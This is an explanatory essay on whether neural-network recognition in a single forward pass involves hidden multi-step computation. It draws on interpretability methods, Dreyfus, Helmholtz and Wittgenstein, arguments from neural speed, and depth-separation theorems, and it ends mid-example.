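# Whether fast recognition in neural networks requires hidden multi-step computation

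## What is being asked: recognition, the forward pass and three kinds of hidden step

An image-recognition network takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a label. For a picture of a large brown-and-white bird over water, the label may be "osprey", even if that picture was not in the training data. Recognition here means assigning an input to a known category or individual. Other networks recognize the name of a basketball player, or a chess position that calls for a certain move. These networks can do this in a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output, layer by layer, without returning to an earlier layer.

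People disagree about whether anything that happens during that run deserves to be called a step. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that expert recognition involves no hidden reasoning. Much of vision science assumes the reverse, that perception involves unconscious inference, and *Recognizing why vision is inferential* (2022) defends that assumption on philosophical grounds. Trained networks offer a way to investigate the question, because a researcher can inspect every number inside them, change one, and run the network again.

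### What happens in a forward pass

A neural network is a long calculation carried out by layers of units, called neurons by loose analogy with brain cells. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its own set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network labels most of them correctly. The weights then stay fixed, so only the activations change from one photograph to the next.

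A standard network also has the same number of layers for every photograph. A blurred osprey at dusk gets exactly as many as a sharp one at noon, and there is no way to spend longer on the hard case. (A language model that writes out its reasoning gets around this limit, since each word or piece of a word it produces goes into a fresh pass. The dispute about recognition concerns what one pass can do.)

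Most current language networks, and many image networks, are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write out what one transformer layer does, and in words it comes to this:

activity after the layer = activity before it + output of the attention module + output of the MLP

The attention module moves information between positions, which are words in a text or patches in a picture. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, rather than replacing it, so layer 20 can directly use what layer 2 added. A thirty-layer network therefore need not perform a chain of thirty steps that each build on the last. The layer count is the maximum number of layers that can build on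 one another, and the number that do so for a given answer has to be investigated.

### Depth, content and inference

"Does recognition involve hidden steps?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first, about depth, is whether there are several operations in sequence, each of which depends on the result of the one before. The second, about content, is whether the computation passes through intermediate results, meaning internal states that carry identifiable information about the input and causally affect the output. The third, about inference, is whether going from those states to the label counts as drawing a conclusion from premises.

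Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it by counting elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, along the longest chain from input to output. The paper doesn't count layers because it is unclear what counts as one, for example whether rescaling activations between two layers is a layer of its own. Its worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, because it multiplies and then cuts off negative values. The second takes four, because it must also add four products between those steps, and adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds. The output layer multiplies and adds without the cutoff, which takes three steps and brings the total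 to nine.

On the same count, Google's smallest Gemma 3 language model needs at most 4,490 steps and the largest at most 11,662, each with the longest text it accepts. These are upper limits because nobody has a practical way to find the shortest computation that gives the same outputs. For the smallest model, doubling the length of the text raises the limit by 8 steps, while making the text harder at the same length does not raise it.

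If a step can be as small as one round of addition, recognition takes many steps in sequence. Combining the 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, two at a time, takes at least 18 rounds. Nobody in the dispute means to deny this. The more interesting question is how many layers have to build on one another, and layers are a reasonable unit for it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closely related to the fine-grained count, the longest stretch of computation that does not pass through human-readable output, and finds that it mostly tracks the number of layers across openly available language models.

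A computation can take several steps in sequence without its intermediate results representing anything about the object being recognized. Suppose a machine has to sort ten photographs, numbered 0 to 9, into ospreys and herons. It uses an arbitrary table to replace the photograph's number with another, repeats this with a second table and a third, and answers "osprey" if the final number is even. The builder adjusted the tables until all ten answers were right. Photograph 4 becomes 7, then 1, then 8, so the machine answers "osprey". Each step needs the result of the one before, but the 7 can be accurately described only as the number that photograph 4 turns into, and doesn't represent a hooked beak or any other feature of the bird.

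Taken as a whole, this machine performs a lookup: it produces an answer stored for a particular input without deriving it from parts. Real networks do something similar. In a series of posts on how language models recall facts, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind isolated five MLP layers in Pythia 2.8B, with about 50,000 neurons, that reliably find an athlete's sport from the athlete's name. The team could not explain how the layers do this, and its fourth post argued that there may be no explanation of the usual kind to find. The argument distinguishes microfeatures, which are true of a single example ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). In a task of pure memorisation, no macrofeature helps with the answer, because if one did, a learner could use it to guess about new cases and the task would no longer be pure memorisation.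 The intermediate states can therefore only be mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the only accurate way to describe it would be to list its activation for each athlete.

The argument is nearly true by definition, and how much it covers depends on how much of a task is memorisation. The team acknowledges that most real cases are mixed. Most English plurals just add an "s", but "children" has to be memorised, and some names hint at the sport. Labelling a new photograph of an osprey is much further from pure memorisation, because the photograph cannot be in any table of stored answers. To label it correctly, the network has to use properties it shares with earlier photographs, such as edges, colours or the shape of a wing, and intermediate results could represent those properties. One should therefore expect readable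 content in the intermediate layers for new images, but little for familiar names, even when the network uses many layers to recall them.

A hidden step can carry information without being part of an inference. In a coin-sorting machine, a slot diverts coins below a certain diameter, a lever then trips for coins above a certain weight, and the bin a coin ends up in depends on both. The lever's position carries information about the coin, but few people would say that the machine infers the coin's value from its diameter and weight. A network that goes from "hooked beak" and "white underside" to "osprey" may or may not be doing something different in kind. That depends on what an inference is, which philosophers disagree about, and no measurement of the network can settle it alone.

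### What "required" can mean

The scrambling machine's three tables can be merged into one that sends photograph 4 straight to 8, so the machine goes through a sequence of operations that its task does not need. Whether a claim that recognition requires hidden steps is true can therefore depend on how strictly one reads "requires".

In the strictest sense, a step is required if no network could do the task without it. Almost no step meets this standard, because a network could use a lookup table instead. For example, a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, roughly 10³⁰. A two-layer network with one neuron for each form and a single output that adds up their responses could label every picture correctly without any interesting intermediate result. Such a network is far too large to build, and one for real photographs would be vastly larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues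 face the same problem with circuits. Any function of n inputs has a circuit of depth n if the circuit can be a giant table, but the table's size grows exponentially with n. They therefore define a network's depth as the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, counting only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights.

A more useful claim is that hidden steps are required in practice, meaning that no network of feasible size, or none that feasible training produces, can do the task without them. Mathematical results can support this claim by showing how fast a shallow network has to grow as the task gets harder. Experiments can support it if shallow networks fail at a task where deep ones succeed, although the training method might also cause that failure. A single shallow network that does the task well refutes the claim for that task.

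The weakest claim is that a particular trained network works in steps. It is tested by examining that network, and the result is not direct evidence about other networks. Sheffield and colleagues separate this claim from the practical one by not counting a shallower network as a representation of the original if it merely matches the original's benchmark scores. Such a network therefore cannot lower the original's measured depth, which describes the network rather than the task. If someone trains a five-layer network to label birds as well as a fifty-layer one, the fifty-layer network may still go through a long series of steps, although the five-layer one shows that the task did not need a series of that length.

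### Probes, ablation, patching and circuit tracing

Researchers look inside a network for features and circuits. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activity, that responds to one describable property of the input. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and researchers often prefer directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together compute something. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activity both to predict the property and to affect what the network does with it. Most of the difficulty is in showing this causal effect.

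The oldest of the common tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity without changing the network. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers. If a probe on layer 6 can detect from the activations whether the bird has a hooked beak, even in pictures it was not trained on, the information is present at layer 6, but the network may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, collect evidence that networks often contain information they don't use. For example, language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. Similarly, the category of an object a person sees can be decoded from large parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise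 it.

A probe can also be too powerful. In the scrambling machine, a probe with its own ten-row table could output "hooked beak" from the meaningless number in the middle by storing which photograph each number came from. This is one reason to prefer very simple probes and to test them on new inputs.

Ablation goes further than reading a network's activity. The researcher removes or silences part of the network and observes how the output changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained a second, small network to rewrite the activity at layer 11 of an image transformer, near the end of the network, as a list of 24,576 numbers. Each number is a candidate feature, and nearly all of them are zero for any one patch of a picture. When the researchers selected the wing of a blue jay, they found an entry that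 was also high for blue feathers in other pictures. They turned that entry down, translated the list back into ordinary activity, added back whatever the rewriting had lost, and let the network finish. The label changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

That is fairly good evidence for one intermediate result, because we can say what the activity represents and the label depends on it. In a second network, the same team turned down a "sand" feature throughout another picture. The sandy patches became "earth, ground" or "water", while the rest of the scene hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would have had the same effect. Still, these examples are hand-picked, and we can learn little about earlier layers from a feature so close to the output. "Blue feathers" might be the end of a long chain or might come from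 a shallow computation on colour.

Ablation can also mislead, because the rest of the system reacts to it. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once. After permanent damage to the same region, however, the song recovers, so much of the immediate effect came from the shock to other circuits. In language models, later components partly compensate for attention modules that a researcher has removed, to a degree that varies by input. The measured effect of an ablation may therefore understate or overstate a component's contribution.

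Activation patching avoids some of this by swapping activity instead of deleting it, as ablation does. Researchers run the network on an osprey and store the activations, then run it on a heron and, partway through, replace one piece of its activity with the corresponding piece from the osprey run. If the label moves towards "osprey", that piece carries something the network uses to tell the two birds apart. Repeating the swap at every layer shows where the difference first becomes decisive. But the result always depends on the comparison, and comparing an osprey with a heron will identify different pieces from comparing it with an eagle. Hu and colleagues note that findings also change with how the input is corrupted and the score used to measure the change.

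Circuit tracing tries to map the whole route from input to output. Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability across a collection of test inputs. In the second, they take a single input and trace which features raise or lower others on the way to its output. The second version usually relies on transcoders, which approximate the hard-to-read MLP layers using separate features. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which a feature for the man and a feature for sport combine into a later feature for talk about basketball. A diagram of these steps is direct evidence that one piece of content leads to another, but it describes the transcoders, so it needs to be checked by ablation or patching in the original network.

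### When a finding amounts to a mechanism

In a position paper that draws on decades of similar trouble in neuroscience, Hu and colleagues set out a standard for moving from such results to a claim about how a network works. They do not expect any single study to meet every demand. They ask researchers to allow for the effects of the measuring method and to show that information is used as well as present, both of which have come up already. They also ask researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, because someone who looks for single neurons will tend to find them, even where the computation is spread over a population.

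An explanation should also separate a feature's causal relevance from its causal role. Turning down "blue feathers" changed the label to Clark's nutcracker, so the feature is relevant. Its role could be to register blue plumage, blueness of any kind, or a general resemblance to jays, and the change of label fits all three more or less well. Telling them apart would require cases where they predict different things, such as a blue car or a jay in a black-and-white photograph. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to test whether an account holds up across other inputs and other training runs. The evidence on this is mixed. Some circuits keep the same overall procedure while the components that carry it out change, and individual features from sparse autoencoders (the kind of rewriting network that Stevens and colleagues used) can fail to reappear when the autoencoder is trained again from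 scratch.

A claim about several steps most needs evidence of organisation, or how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues' model case is an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, activity did not recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Neither result alone would have shown much, but together they indicated that either half can keep the preparation going and can restore the other. An equivalent test for the osprey would be to suppress an early feature, such as the curve of a beak, and check that a later feature for birds of prey weakens and that the label changes. One would then restore the later feature by hand, with the early one still suppressed, and see whether "osprey" returns. If it does, the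 early feature was acting on the label through the later one.

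## The claim that recognition involves no hidden inference

In 1867 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz coined the term "unconscious inference" for a process he believed occurs whenever we see. What reaches the eye usually fits more than one arrangement of objects. For example, a disc that is pale at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc upside down looks like a dent, although the shading alone would fit either shape. An explanation in Helmholtz's spirit is that the visual system has learned from experience that light usually comes from above, and combines this with the shading to conclude that the disc is a bump. People are not aware of doing this and can't stop. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, calls such inferences "smart bets" and uses them to explain why an illusion persists even in someone who knows it is an illusion.

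Helmholtz could not accept the view that instant, effortless perception must be free of inference, because the inferences he described are themselves instant and effortless. In *Ueber den Ursprung der richtigen Deutung unserer Sinneseindrücke* ("On the origin of the correct interpretation of our sense impressions"), he attributed that view to older philosophers and psychologists, who thought that anything arising in perception immediately, without reflection, and in the same way in everyone was a direct product of how the nervous system is built.

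Hubert Dreyfus and Ludwig Wittgenstein both resisted the idea that recognition must involve a hidden process of this kind, but for different reasons. Dreyfus made a claim about how experts and their brains work, which evidence can support or undermine. Wittgenstein objected to an assumption about what recognising must consist of, and it is much less clear that a discovery about brains or networks could bear on his objection.

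### From following rules to seeing what to do

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, bases his case on how people acquire skills, which he describes in five stages with driving and chess as the main examples. A novice driver follows rules about features anyone can pick out, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also uses cues learned only from experience, such as the sound of a racing engine. Soon there are too many of these to keep track of, so a competent driver chooses a goal and ignores whatever doesn't bear on it. Coming off a motorway, he considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, concludes that he is going too fast, and works out whether to lift his foot off the accelerator or brake. A proficient driver sees at once that he is going too fast but still has to decide what to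 do, while an expert also sees what to do and does it.

According to Dreyfus, expert drivers distinguish situations more finely than proficient drivers do. A proficient driver may see only that he is taking two bends too fast, while an expert also sees that one calls for lifting his foot and the other for braking. Dreyfus thinks the brain gradually divides situations into classes until every situation in a class calls for the same action, which leaves nothing to calculate. He mentions an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position, and points out that excellent players can take only five to ten seconds a move without playing much worse.

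This is a fairly plausible description of what expertise feels like. But Helmholtz could accept it too, since people aren't supposed to feel unconscious inferences. To rule out such inferences, Dreyfus needs an argument about the processes underlying the experience.

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argue against the view that experts unconsciously apply a theory of their domain, made up of facts and rules. They object that experts are rarely, if ever, aware of applying such a theory, and that engineers who tried to draw one out of experts found it extremely frustrating. The expert systems built from those rules never reached true expert level in fields where anyone could check. The brothers add that experts respond too quickly and easily to be applying a theory, and that neural networks could already behave with some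 intelligence although their workings could not be read as the application of one. They concede that the view is "not provably mistaken".

They also consider the view, which they attribute to the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, that an expert stores tens of thousands of past cases and retrieves those most like the present one. They object that nobody can say what makes two cases similar, or how to combine cases that suggest different responses. They add that retrieval could not explain how fast experts are, and that networks do not store experiences separately.

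The failure of expert systems is evidence against rules that experts can state, but it provides little evidence about rules that nobody can put into words, which Helmholtz's theory would need. The argument from neural networks is stronger, but it depends on what trained networks contain, and by 1992 researchers had looked inside only a few small ones.

### A feed-forward network as the model of an expert

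Dreyfus uses the feed-forward network to explain how past experience could affect what experts do now if they neither apply rules nor look up cases. In such a network, activity passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Once training has adjusted the connection weights, inputs similar to the training examples produce the same or similar outputs. Training on a thousand photographs of ospreys changes the network's weights, but the network does not store the photographs or search through them when it labels the next bird.

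That is an accurate account of how such a network runs. Dreyfus also writes that the network cannot even retrieve specific memories, which is too strong. A language model that has memorised which sport each athlete plays does store facts about particular people, although in its weights and not as separate records.

This model allows recognition to take several operations in sequence, as it does in a feed-forward network with many layers, and Dreyfus did not object to that. He further claimed that skilled action does not require brain representations that can be interpreted semantically, meaning internal states that stand for something one could name.

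Dreyfus's account of the brain relies on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits learn. In Freeman's theory, learning gives the brain's activity something like a landscape of valleys. An incomplete sensory signal places the activity on a slope, and the activity settles into the valley that past experience has linked with the object. Dreyfus accepts that the settled state is a representation, but "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action based on it.

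This weak sense is close to what interpretability researchers mean by a feature, so the disagreement is partly verbal, about how much a state has to do to be called a "representation". The substantive part is about what lies between the raw input and the settled state.

### What the hidden layers should look like

The Dreyfus brothers had been more specific in the late 1980s. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they write that a network's hidden nodes, the units between its input and its output, may correspond to features that a person could recognise and use to solve the problem, but need not.

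Their main example is a network by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that learned facts about family relationships. Hinton did not give the network the features people use to think about families, such as generation and nationality, but after training, some of its nodes roughly corresponded to them. Most nodes had no interpretation, and even those that did also responded to other features. When training began from certain other random weights, the network seemed to learn the same facts without obviously using generation or nationality.

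The brothers anticipate the reply that every feed-forward network detects features in some sense. One can always name a first-layer node after the set of inputs that activate it, and a node in each later layer after the combinations of nodes in the previous layer that activate it. The brothers call these "highly abstract features" and argue that they explain nothing about the domain, because they are not stable. If the network had to learn one more input-output pair that it previously got wrong, at least some nodes would need new descriptions.

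How much this predicts depends on how one reads "need not". If the claim is only that some possible network could recognise things without describable features, a giant lookup table already makes it true, and no finding about a real network could make it false. The claim is testable if it means that the hidden layers of networks people can actually train generally work without features a person could describe. Evidence against it would be a describable feature in a hidden layer that changes the network's answer when a researcher alters it. By the brothers' own argument, the feature should also keep its meaning when the network learns something new. If researchers searched competent networks thoroughly and found almost no such features, Dreyfus would look right.

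The "blue feathers" entry that Stevens and colleagues turned down is such a feature, but it is only one, and it is close to the output. The condition about stability is harder to judge. A single new example could easily reorganise a network as small as Hinton's, but it would barely change the weights of one trained on a million photographs. But some sparse-autoencoder features fail to reappear after retraining, which is some evidence for the kind of instability the brothers had in mind, although the sparse autoencoders themselves may be the cause.

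A layer can represent generation and nationality as separate directions in its activity even if every node in it responds to both, so the observation that nodes respond to several features at once is a weaker objection than it seems.

A story the brothers tell against neural networks also complicates their own case. According to what they call a legend, the army trained an early network to detect tanks behind trees, and it did well until researchers took a new set of pictures. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect sunshine. The brothers use the story to show that a network may not share our sense of which things are similar. But whoever solved the mystery found a property that anyone can name, and it explained both the network's successes and its failures. This doesn't prove that any node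 stood for sunshine, but it does show that a network can pick up on nameable properties its trainers did not intend, and that someone who looked only for tanks would have called its hidden layer unreadable.

### Experts who attend, know things and calculate

*Against a "Mindless" Account of Perceptual Expertise*, a critique based on research in psychology and neuroscience, challenges Dreyfus where his case looks strongest. It grants that experts tend to take in familiar objects as wholes, quickly and without knowing how they do it. When radiologists fail to report an abnormality, their eyes have most often rested on it for a relatively long time, so they may have registered it without realising.

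But experts outside the laboratory also know many facts, and the critique argues that these facts affect what they see. Subtle pelvic fractures are hard to spot on an X-ray, but a radiologist is more likely to find one if they know that the patient is a hurdler and that hurdlers often have such fractures. Context has a similar effect on everyone. In a 1975 experiment, people who saw a picture of a kitchen recognised a loaf of bread faster than they recognised a mailbox.

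The most direct evidence in the critique comes from Assaf Harel and colleagues, who scanned the brains of car experts and novices. The participants watched a rapid series of pictures and responded whenever the same thing appeared twice in a row. Two cars counted as the same if they shared a make and model, whatever their colour or angle. The experts beat the novices on cars but not on aeroplanes, and cars produced widespread extra activity in the experts' brains, including in areas associated with voluntary attention. In a second experiment, the participants attended only to cars in half the trials and only to aeroplanes in the other half. When the experts attended to aeroplanes, their brains responded to cars almost exactly as the novices' brains did. If expert recognition were automatic, the cars should have triggered the extra activity anyway.

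This is a real problem for Dreyfus's claim that attention plays no part in expert performance. It is less clear that the experts could no longer recognise the cars, because their task on those trials did not involve cars. Another objection in the critique is that a feed-forward model can't account for the flexibility of birdwatchers, who identify something as a bird, a wren or a Carolina wren with equal ease, depending on the task. That seems wrong to me as an objection to networks in general, because a network can have a separate output for each label and produce all three at once.

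Attention and background knowledge act on recognition from outside the feed-forward path. A standard image network has no intentions and no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, yet it can still label ospreys. Human experts evidently use more than Dreyfus's model contains, but that doesn't settle whether a single pass through the layers includes anything like an inference.

Other critics point out that experts do calculate. The psychologist Fernand Gobet wrote in 2018 that the Dreyfus brothers had ignored evidence, going back to Adriaan de Groot's work on chess players in the 1940s, that experts do considerable search when necessary. Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse called this a caricature in their reply, *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”* (2018). They cited a section of the brothers' 1986 book on how experts deliberate when they are unsure.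 The brothers' claim that experts "don't solve problems and don't make decisions" applied only "when things are proceeding normally". A chess master may look several moves ahead, but he then judges the resulting positions by intuition.

The reply answers Gobet but narrows the claim. Experts sometimes search, and the intuition the brothers describe evaluates each position along the way. The single act of recognition therefore needs explaining, and we can't learn what happens within it by observing that experts also deliberate. Networks that choose a chess move in one forward pass are useful here because researchers can examine their internal computation.

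### Wittgenstein on what recognising consists in

In *The Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students in Cambridge, Wittgenstein objects to the idea that recognising something requires comparing it with a mental image. He imagines someone who is told to fetch a red flower from a meadow and has only the word to go on. Wittgenstein agrees that this person could carry a red image in his mind and compare it with the flowers, or use a chart of colour samples instead. But usually we just "walk up to a flower and pick it, without comparing it to anything".

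He supports this with a second order, "imagine a red patch". If understanding the word "red" always required a red image to compare things with, a person would have to imagine a red patch before he could obey the order to imagine one, and nobody thinks that. So a person can at least sometimes act correctly on the word without first producing a sample, and understanding it can't always consist in comparison.

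Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, applies the same thought to familiar things. If someone asks whether you recognised your desk when you came into your room this morning, you will say "certainly", but Wittgenstein thinks it would be misleading to say that an act of recognition had taken place. The desk was not strange to you and did not surprise you, and there may be nothing more to report. He writes that we get a false picture of recognising if we think it always consists in comparing two impressions, as though we carried a picture of the desk around and checked the desk against it.

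He also explains why the picture is attractive. A German who speaks English well may use turns of phrase that come from German, as if he were unconsciously translating, although he does not construct the German sentence first. In the same way, our thinking can look like a translation from some more primitive process. A network may likewise give the answer that a certain chain of reasoning would have produced, even though it never carried out that reasoning.

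Wittgenstein is arguing against the idea that there *must* be a comparison because recognition would otherwise be impossible. He is not predicting that brains or networks contain no intermediate steps. In *The Blue Book* he considers a model of the mind that would explain its observed activities and might have to be very complicated. He says that the problems it raises are psychological, to be solved by the methods of natural science, and that this side of the mind does not interest him.

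If researchers found that a network recognises ospreys by comparing each photograph with a stored template, they would have learned how that network does it, but not that recognising an osprey consists in making such a comparison. Another network, or a person, might recognise the bird just as well in a different way. In a parallel case in the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein denies that someone who guesses the time reads it off an inner clock. The body does have internal clocks, but their discovery did not show that people consult them as they would a watch.

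Wittgenstein gives little support to either Dreyfus's claim about hidden layers or the opposing view. His remarks do undermine the argument that because recognition happened, a hidden inference must have happened too. Anyone who believes in the inference has to find evidence for it. Even then, philosophers may disagree about whether to call the process inference, as Nico Orlandi and J. Brendan Ritchie do about vision.

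### The argument from speed

The Dreyfus brothers relied several times on the speed of experts, and speed does limit what a brain can do. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, while computer components are about a million times faster. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people do many complex things in a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called this the most obvious constraint that biology places on theories of how cognition is organised. A program that needs thousands of sequential steps therefore can't be how the brain recognises a face.

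Recognition may be faster still. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs they had not seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked them to respond if the picture contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a difference in brain activity between pictures with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

Neurons in the cortex rarely fire much more than a hundred times a second, so a processing stage in which each neuron receives a signal or two takes roughly 10 milliseconds. At that rate, 150 milliseconds allows 15 stages. The signal takes perhaps 50 milliseconds to pass through the eye and reach the cortex, which leaves time for about ten stages after that. This is a rough figure for recognising a coarse category. Telling an osprey from other birds of prey might take longer, and feedback between brain areas could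 then add stages. The early difference might also reflect a simple visual property that photographs of animals tend to share, in which case recognising the animal could take longer too.

Ten stages are too few for a long serial search. A chess master who compared a position with 50,000 stored types one at a time, at 10 milliseconds each, would need more than eight minutes. But ten stages are enough for a short inference. Going from edges to the curve of a beak, from the beak and a white underside to "bird of prey", and from there to "osprey" would take perhaps half a dozen stages.

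They also don't rule out stored cases, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus rejected partly because experts are so fast. A brain could compare a chess position with all 50,000 types at the same time, in one stage, and then pick the best match. Picking it would take 16 rounds if the brain compares the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, or two rounds if each unit can pick the best of a thousand candidates at once.

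The evidence from chess is weaker than the evidence from photographs. Five to ten seconds a move is fast for conscious analysis, but it is long enough for 500 to 1,000 sequential stages of 10 milliseconds each. Play at that speed is good evidence that masters can manage without much deliberate calculation, but it doesn't rule out the hidden calculation that someone in Helmholtz's position would propose.

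The argument from speed does not apply to artificial networks, because how quickly a network answers is almost no evidence of how many steps it took. At 10 milliseconds a step, the smallest Gemma 3 model's upper limit of 4,490 steps would take 45 seconds, but a modern chip can finish the whole pass in a fraction of a second. The comparison is loose, because a neuron can add up thousands of signals in a single stage, and each of the model's steps is much smaller.

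## What mathematics says about the number of steps recognition needs

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, as long as the inputs stay within fixed bounds and the layer is wide enough. Kurt Hornik extended the result to more kinds of neurons in 1991. Pixel values are bounded, so if some continuous function gives every photograph the right score for "osprey", a network with one hidden layer can match it almost exactly. *Learning Functions* (2016) points out that deep networks can also approximate any continuous function, so deep and shallow networks differ in how large they must be to reach a given accuracy.

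Cybenko's result means that recognition never strictly requires a second hidden layer. But it puts no limit on how wide the single layer has to be, so the network could be as impractical as a giant lookup table.

A common type of neuron, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. If a network has one input, the sum of 100 ReLUs is a line with at most 100 bends. Extra width allows more bends, and with enough of them the line can follow any curve, but each bend needs its own neuron.

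### Folding a line ten times

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, constructed a function for which paying bend by bend is extremely wasteful. It starts from the tent map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is at most ½, and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, like a tent. Two ReLUs are enough to compute it:

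tent(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

The output is again between 0 and 1, so one can apply the tent map again. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first output rises from 0 to 1, so the second output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. The second output does the same as x goes from ½ to 1. The graph of the map applied twice therefore has two peaks and four straight pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications in total give 1,024.

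A network can do this with ten layers of two ReLUs each. (Telgarsky's version has twenty layers because it passes each tent through another ReLU, which is unnecessary for inputs between 0 and 1.) A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons, because the graph has 1,023 bends and each neuron supplies at most one. Similarly, a strip of paper folded in half ten times has 1,023 creases when opened out, because each fold goes through every layer of paper at once.

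A shallow network can need many more units than a deep one even when a few errors are allowed. Take 1,024 evenly spaced inputs whose correct labels alternate between 0 and 1. The ten-layer network labels all of them correctly. A network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs computes a line with at most 101 straight pieces, which can cross the halfway mark between 0 and 1 at most 201 times. Its predicted label therefore changes at most 201 times across the inputs, while the correct label changes 1,023 times. By Telgarsky's bound, it gets at least a fifth of the labels wrong.

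Replacing depth with width takes far fewer neurons if some depth remains. Suppose a network has fifty layers of two neurons and applies the tent map fifty times. A single hidden layer would need about 10¹⁵ neurons to compute the same function. But a network with five hidden layers can apply the map ten times in each layer, using 1,024 neurons per layer, and many ordinary networks have layers that wide. The total is 5,120 neurons instead of 100. So even for a function designed to favour depth, removing nine tenths of the layers is practical, and the number of neurons becomes unmanageable only when almost no depth is left.

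Mathematicians call results of this kind depth separations. Telgarsky (2016) proved a more general one in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number k, there is a function that a network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes exactly, but that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ neurons can approximate well. The deep network also has few distinct parameters, only four more than it has inputs, as *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) emphasises.

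For k = 20, the theorem shows that twenty-layer networks would need more than a million neurons to match a network with 16,008 layers and 24,012 neurons. For k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 neurons, but the theorem only rules out shallower networks with up to 1,024, so it gives no evidence that depth saves neurons at that size. In 2016, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved a result for a case that this theorem does not cover. They showed that, for some functions of many inputs, going from three layers to two (including the output layer) makes the required width grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

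### What one step is allowed to do

The number of steps a task takes also depends on how much a single step can do. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a row of switches has an odd number turned on. In 1986 Johan Håstad proved that if a circuit of AND and OR gates has a fixed depth, the number of gates it needs for this task grows exponentially with the length of the row. The simplest such circuit has one AND gate for every pattern with an odd number of switches on, and an OR gate that combines them. For 30 switches it needs 536,870,912 AND gates.

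If each step can instead compare a sum with a threshold, one hidden layer of 30 units is enough to compute parity, which is whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. Unit 1 outputs 1 if at least one switch is on, unit 2 if at least two are on, and so on up to unit 30. The output neuron adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. With five switches on, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with six it gives 0. Parity is hard for shallow circuits of AND and OR gates but easy for shallow networks of threshold units, because each unit can add up all the inputs.

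A theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 is an extreme example of this. It implies that three layers, with a number of nodes proportional to the square of the number of inputs, can compute any continuous function exactly. But the nodes have to use specially made functions, which, as Telgarsky notes, have a fractal structure. The computation takes few steps because each step can be extraordinarily complicated. The number of steps recognition needs therefore depends on what counts as a step, and results about standard networks are informative because their neurons perform only simple operations.

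### How parallel work shortens a chain

Even when each step is simple, a task that looks sequential may not need many steps in sequence. Suppose a lift serves three floors. Each button press moves it up or down one floor, except that "up" does nothing at the top and "down" does nothing at the bottom. One way to find where the lift is after 1,000 presses is to track it through every press.

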